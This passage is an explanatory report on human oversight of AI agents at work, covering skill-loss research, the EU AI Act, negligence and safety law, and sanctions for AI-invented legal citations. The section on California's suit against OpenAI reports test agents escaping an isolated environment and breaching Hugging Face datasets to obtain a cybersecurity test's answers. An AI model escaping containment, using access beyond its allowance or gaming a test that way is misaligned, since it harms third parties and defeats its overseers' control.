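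*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar problem with memory. Right after a session, 22 of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used it. People who can't remember what was in their work are poorly placed to answer for it, as the named-owner view requires.

Two experiments with fractions gave different results on whether practising with an AI assistant makes people do worse later without it. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 problems, and some of them had an AI assistant for the first 12. Once it was removed, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, with 704 people, those who had practised with an assistant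 scored 62% on a later test without it, compared with 65% for those who had never had one, and the difference could easily have been chance.

Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less damage because it gave full answers only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of people with unrestricted access ever asked. In the other research, 61% said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. If this explanation is right, whoever configures an AI system has some control over how much its users learn.

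AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the research, including an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

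Few of these experiments followed anyone for long, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like Shen and Tamkin's don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Fan adds that nobody currently has the data to tell whether AI is eroding skills across populations. There is reasonably good evidence that people learn less when an AI does the part they needed to practise, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose what they already know. A company should therefore worry first about new staff, such as a clerk who has never matched invoices without the agent.

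### What management can do besides courses

Managers can't judge people's skills from the work they produce with an agent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study with logic puzzles in which people did worse without AI than their earlier performance with it would have predicted. La Malfa and colleagues recommend regular skill assessments. For the clerk, this could be a batch of old invoices to match by hand, where the correct matches are already known.

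The same exercise can serve as practice. If the clerk matches 20 invoices a month at six minutes each, that takes two hours a month, or a little over 1% of a full-time job. Similarly, in 2013 America's aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that autopilots were weakening their skills.

The experiments described here support unaided practice for learners, but none tested whether two hours a month would preserve an experienced worker's skill. The company would also have to switch the agent off during the session. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

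Rotation would let two clerks share the practice, with one reviewing the agent's payments while the other handles the cases the agent can't process. Both would stay familiar with the work, and each could cover for the other. But a clerk who returns to a task after a month may have missed a change in how a supplier bills. None of these experiments involved rotation, so the company should give each clerk some planted errors before and after rotation starts to see whether it helps.

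Protecting some work for junior staff is harder because it costs more. A new clerk learns what a normal invoice looks like by processing routine ones, but these are also the first work a company gives to an agent. The clerk then starts out reviewing the agent's work without that experience. Fan cites economic research on this problem, including early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors.

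The company could have new clerks match their first few hundred invoices alone, then let them ask the agent for explanations, and only later have them approve its work. This would be slow. On one task in the study of programming students, those without AI took 11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9 for those with it. A manager who counts only finished invoices will see the extra time as waste.

Beginners may need this protection more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of practising with AI improved more slowly than those who didn't, but there was no such difference among users linked to elite competitions. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused the slower improvement. One explanation is that stronger programmers use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it as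 a replacement.

Planted errors can train clerks as well as measure their performance, if the clerks learn which signs revealed each error, as in the lessons by Mozannar and colleagues. Of the evidence cited here, those lessons come closest to testing this method, and they worked in one of two tasks.

Maier and colleagues also tested feedback on people's own habits. After each exercise, some participants saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message didn't tell them what to do next. The groups that saw these messages asked for the full answer in about 12% of exercises, compared with 16% in the other groups. They also scored about 66% on the unaided test, compared with 60%.

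The improvement in test scores is less certain than the change in behaviour. It was statistically significant in the one-sided analysis the researchers had planned, but the usual 95% interval just includes no effect. In other groups, people earned more points for relying less on the assistant. They used it less overall, but the incentive had no significant effect on either outcome.

For the clerk, such feedback might be a weekly note that they had approved 61 of 64 large payments without opening the invoice. The note would take little effort to produce, since the approval system already has the data. But the company should send it only to the clerk, because using it in performance reviews would encourage clerks to open invoices only to improve their numbers.

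A clerk who has time for practice and doesn't use it has neglected a duty. More often, though, the session won't happen because it is the end of the month and payments are late. If a manager cancels it every time, the company can't fairly blame the clerk for failing to recognise a bad invoice, even if the clerk has a certificate from an AI course. Skipping practice saves money immediately, while the loss of skill may not show for years, so some companies will probably keep skipping it unless a law or professional body holds them responsible for their reviewers' competence.

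## How law and professional rules divide the duties

The European Union's AI Act will make companies responsible for their reviewers' competence, but only for certain systems and not before December 2027. Until then, and for most office agents after that, a company's duties come mainly from older rules on negligence, workplace safety and professional conduct.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

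The Act, which the EU passed in 2024, divides responsibility for an AI system mainly between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system "under its authority" for anything other than personal use, according to the legal definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. A company that buys an invoice agent is its deployer, and a company that builds one for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The clerk is neither, because they use the agent under the company's authority.

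The duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, evaluating staff or judging creditworthiness. Agents have no category of their own, so their classification depends on what the system is for. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants.

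For systems like the ones discussed so far, the position in December 2026 would be roughly this:

| System, if a company used it in the EU | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | AI literacy (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Almost certainly doesn't apply | Applies now |
| System that approves or refuses consumer loans | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Applies now |
| System that ranks job applicants | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Applies now |
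| AI in a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Applies now |

These dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that providers need were late. The Omnibus weakened Article 4 but didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

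Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore install an underwriting system in November 2027 and have none of the oversight duties for years. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so how long the exemption lasts will depend heavily on whether that counts as a significant change.

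### What the three articles require

Article 14 is mainly for providers. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
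- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A system that gave the loan officer no way to correct a refusal would probably fail this test.

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Under it, a bank would have to assign oversight of its underwriting system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Naming an officer who has no power to override the system wouldn't satisfy this. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and assume that it is enough. The list of requirements doesn't include enough time to review each case, though a regulator might treat that as part of "support", which the article doesn't define.

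The bank would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank had reason to think the system endangered people's health, safety or rights, it would have to stop using the system and tell the provider and the regulator. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

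The bank must tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system to decide about them, and an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using one on the workers. The second duty protects people whom a system ranks or monitors, but it doesn't obviously cover an officer who only supervises the system. Another article lets people who receive an important decision ask the deployer to explain the AI's part in it, so the bank would have to give applicants who ask the explanation that the officers in Lee and colleagues' interviews struggled to give.

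Only Article 4 matters for the invoice company. From February 2025 it required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU said it made the change because of the burden on smaller firms. A company could probably comply with a short general course. There is little evidence that such courses help people catch errors, so the weaker wording may reduce safety less than it first appears.

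A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. The Act places no duty on the employee whom the bank picks as overseer, and the bank can't pass its own duty on to that employee.

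### When a company answers for its staff and its software

In common-law countries, such as Britain, Canada and the United States, an employer generally must compensate outsiders harmed by its employees' carelessness at work, even if management did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. A company usually can't avoid liability by showing that it had banned the method the employee used, as long as the employee was doing the company's work. An employee who secretly used an agent to answer customers could therefore make the company liable.

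Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for the fault of a person, and an AI agent isn't a person in law. If an agent harms someone and no employee's carelessness contributed, the victim has to find another argument, such as that the company itself was negligent.

A small Canadian case shows how this can work. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, airline staff later told Moffatt that Air Canada didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference in fare, about 880 Canadian dollars, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

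In a case decided in 2024, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

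Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. *It was my chatbot not me*, by the Canadian law firm Lerners, lists the five elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement was wrong, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and this caused a loss. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal didn't think customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

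The decision is less important than people often assume. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow private-law scholars that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, whereas an agent might take an action, such as cancelling the booking. And because the claim rested on negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The case does illustrate how little the customer needs to know about the company's internal arrangements, since Moffatt didn't have to find out who had configured the chatbot or who was supposed to check it.

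In the £40,000 fraud, the company is the victim and still owes the real supplier. Under English law, it could in principle try to recover the money from the clerk. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had injured a colleague was liable to his employer for failing to take reasonable care. The employer's insurer had brought the claim, and insurers later agreed not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. Employers rarely sue staff for honest mistakes, so the clerk has more reason to worry about being dismissed than about being sued.

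### Workplace safety law as a second route

An employer can break workplace safety law by exposing staff to a risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Safety law therefore suits latent conditions, such as giving someone more approvals than they can handle, better than negligence does. In February 2026, New South Wales passed an amendment that LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* describes as Australia's first express safety duty aimed at digital work systems.

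The amendment defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which would include the invoice agent. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains two changes to employers' duties. One makes clear that the existing duty to protect workers extends to risks from such systems. The other is a new duty to ensure that the way a system allocates work doesn't endanger workers' health and safety. Both require only what is "reasonably practicable". Under the new duty, according to Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems*, employers must consider four risks:

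- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring;
- unlawful discrimination.

The main duties had not started when the regulator described their status in June 2026, although Mondaq writes as if employers must already meet them. Only the provisions for writing guidelines were in force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that the rest will begin on a date the state government announces, at least a month after the guidelines are published. The regulator planned three stages of consultation first.

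If the clerk worked in Sydney, the two hundred approvals a day might count as an unreasonable workload once the law starts, since the agent generates the work. But the law would protect the clerk's health, not the company's money or its suppliers, and a clerk with a comfortable workload can still approve a fraudulent payment. The employer would also have to be careful about how it tried to fix poor reviewing, because timing every approval or ranking clerks by how many planted errors they catch could become one of the risks on the list.

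Workers also have duties, but under the state's existing 2011 Act. They must take reasonable care of themselves and others, follow reasonable safety instructions and cooperate with reasonable policies. Directors and other senior officers have a personal duty of due diligence, so a finance director who knew about the clerk's workload and ignored it could be in more legal trouble than the clerk.

Union officials with a safety permit can already inspect a workplace's systems if they suspect a breach. The amendment also lets them require the employer to help them access and inspect a digital system, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. Without that help, an official could look at the clerk's screen and learn nothing about how the agent decides what to send.

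Britain has no equivalent amendment, but its Health and Safety at Work Act has required employers to provide safe systems of work since 1974. The duty is general enough that a union or inspector could argue that it covers work an AI agent assigns.

### What lawyers owe when they use AI

Lawyers are a useful comparison because their profession places duties on both the person who uses AI and the people who manage that person. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, on how those rules apply to generative AI. Such opinions are influential but don't bind courts or disciplinary bodies, according to Taylor English's *American Bar Association Issues Guidance on Ethical Use of GAI*.

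National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) summarises lawyers' duties when they use generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can do and where it fails. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for a meeting needs less checking than a case the lawyer intends to cite to a judge. The lawyer must also protect clients' confidential information, tell clients about the use of AI in some circumstances, avoid misleading the court, and charge a reasonable fee. A lawyer who bills by the hour can't charge for time the tool saved.

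Managers have separate duties. Those who run a firm must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow the professional rules, including by training them. Under the model rules, a manager who learns of a violation in time to prevent the damage but does nothing is also responsible for the violation.

Junior lawyers must follow professional rules even under orders, but they don't break those rules by accepting a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. A finance clerk has no comparable rule to rely on when a manager says that opening every invoice is unnecessary.

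Judges have had many chances to apply such duties, because lawyers keep submitting documents with citations that an AI has invented. In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, after a reasonable inquiry. If the lawyer breaks this rule, the firm is jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. Judges can also punish lawyers under other powers, and they have divided the blame very differently:

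| Case | What went wrong | Individual lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | ChatGPT invented cases, and the lawyers stood by them after the court asked | Two lawyers owed $5,000 jointly with the firm | Jointly liable for the same $5,000 |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, February 2025) | Eight of nine cited cases didn't exist | The drafter paid $3,000 and had to leave the case; two others paid $1,000 each | No sanction |
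| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, May 2025) | About nine of 27 citations were wrong | No sanction | Two firms owed about $31,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, July 2025) | One lawyer added ChatGPT's citations to two motions unchecked | Three lawyers received reprimands, lost the case and faced referral to the state bar | No sanction |

In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm without telling them that the citations came from AI. The colleagues put it into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, saw a collective failure and declined to punish the individuals, who had been open about their mistakes. The case also supports the duty to disclose an agent's part in a document, since the second firm didn't know AI had been used.

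In *Johnson*, the firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval to use it for legal research. The judge found that the firm had acted reasonably, but removed three of its lawyers from the case. One was the head of the practice group, who hadn't used ChatGPT, but whose name was on the motions and who hadn't checked the citations.

These decisions come close to the fair version of named ownership because a lawyer, unlike the invoice clerk, can look up a citation in minutes, has the training to interpret the result, and can refuse to sign. The risk of the *Johnson* decision is that other companies might conclude that a written policy is enough to shift the blame to their staff. The firm in that case had done more than write a policy, and most employers' rules would look weaker if a judge examined the workload of the staff who have to follow them.

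### California's suit against OpenAI

None of the lawyers' cases led to a penalty for the company whose model invented the citations. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to hold a developer responsible in another way, by suing OpenAI over how it tests its models.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

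California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta rejects the idea that the AI went "rogue". The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has told investigators there were more than 80.

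The suit has two legal bases. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California counties and cities have used it against makers of lead paint. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders are probably the bigger threat.

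OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its willingness to keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

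Even if California wins, the result may not help an employer whose purchased agent pays a fraudster. OpenAI trained the models, but it also ran the agents and decided what they could access. It was therefore both developer and embedding organisation, and much of the complaint concerns failures in the second role, such as weak monitoring.

The EU's new rules on defective products treat software, including AI, as a product. They are due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim compensation, for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company that loses money would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

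### Where the team designer fits in

These rules cover different harms, but they mostly agree that the organisation has to act. They differ more over the individual who checks the AI's work, and hardly any of them mention the person who configured it:

| Rules | Organisation | Person who uses or checks the AI | Person who configured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Choose capable overseers, monitor the system and stop it if necessary | No duties of their own | No duties of their own |
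| Negligence in common-law countries | Compensate outsiders for staff's carelessness | Can be liable, but the employer usually pays | The same as any employee |
| New South Wales safety law | Protect workers from risks that digital systems create | Take reasonable care and follow reasonable instructions | The same as any worker |
| American lawyers' rules | Managers set policies and train staff, and courts can fine the firm | Understand the tool and check its output | If not a lawyer, none directly, but a supervising lawyer must take reasonable care |

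In some laws, "designer" means a business. The 2011 Act in New South Wales places duties on businesses that design machinery or buildings for workplaces, but those duties don't apply to an employee who sets an agent's permissions. Singapore's framework lists duties for product teams, but it is voluntary.

A designer's choices can still change the company's legal position. Suppose someone in the invoice company reconfigures a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, this new, high-risk purpose turns the company from a deployer into a provider, with all the duties of building in oversight. The person who made the change might not know this. Since the Omnibus, the original provider has had to tell the new one about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not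 turn its product into a high-risk system, as many suppliers presumably will.

A designer's knowledge can also matter in court. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one company's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake the other side must have known about. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known, because the program had no knowledge of its own, and the majority decided against the exchange. The program always gave the same output for the same input. Courts may need a different test for agents built on language models, because their output can vary for the same input and their designers can foresee much less of what they will do.

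In both situations, the legal consequences fall on the company. If it wants the designer to test permissions, record the reasons for them and refuse an unsafe launch, it has to write those duties into the designer's job and give the designer the authority to carry them out. Otherwise, an employee could give the invoice agent permission to change bank details without breaching any duty specific to that role.
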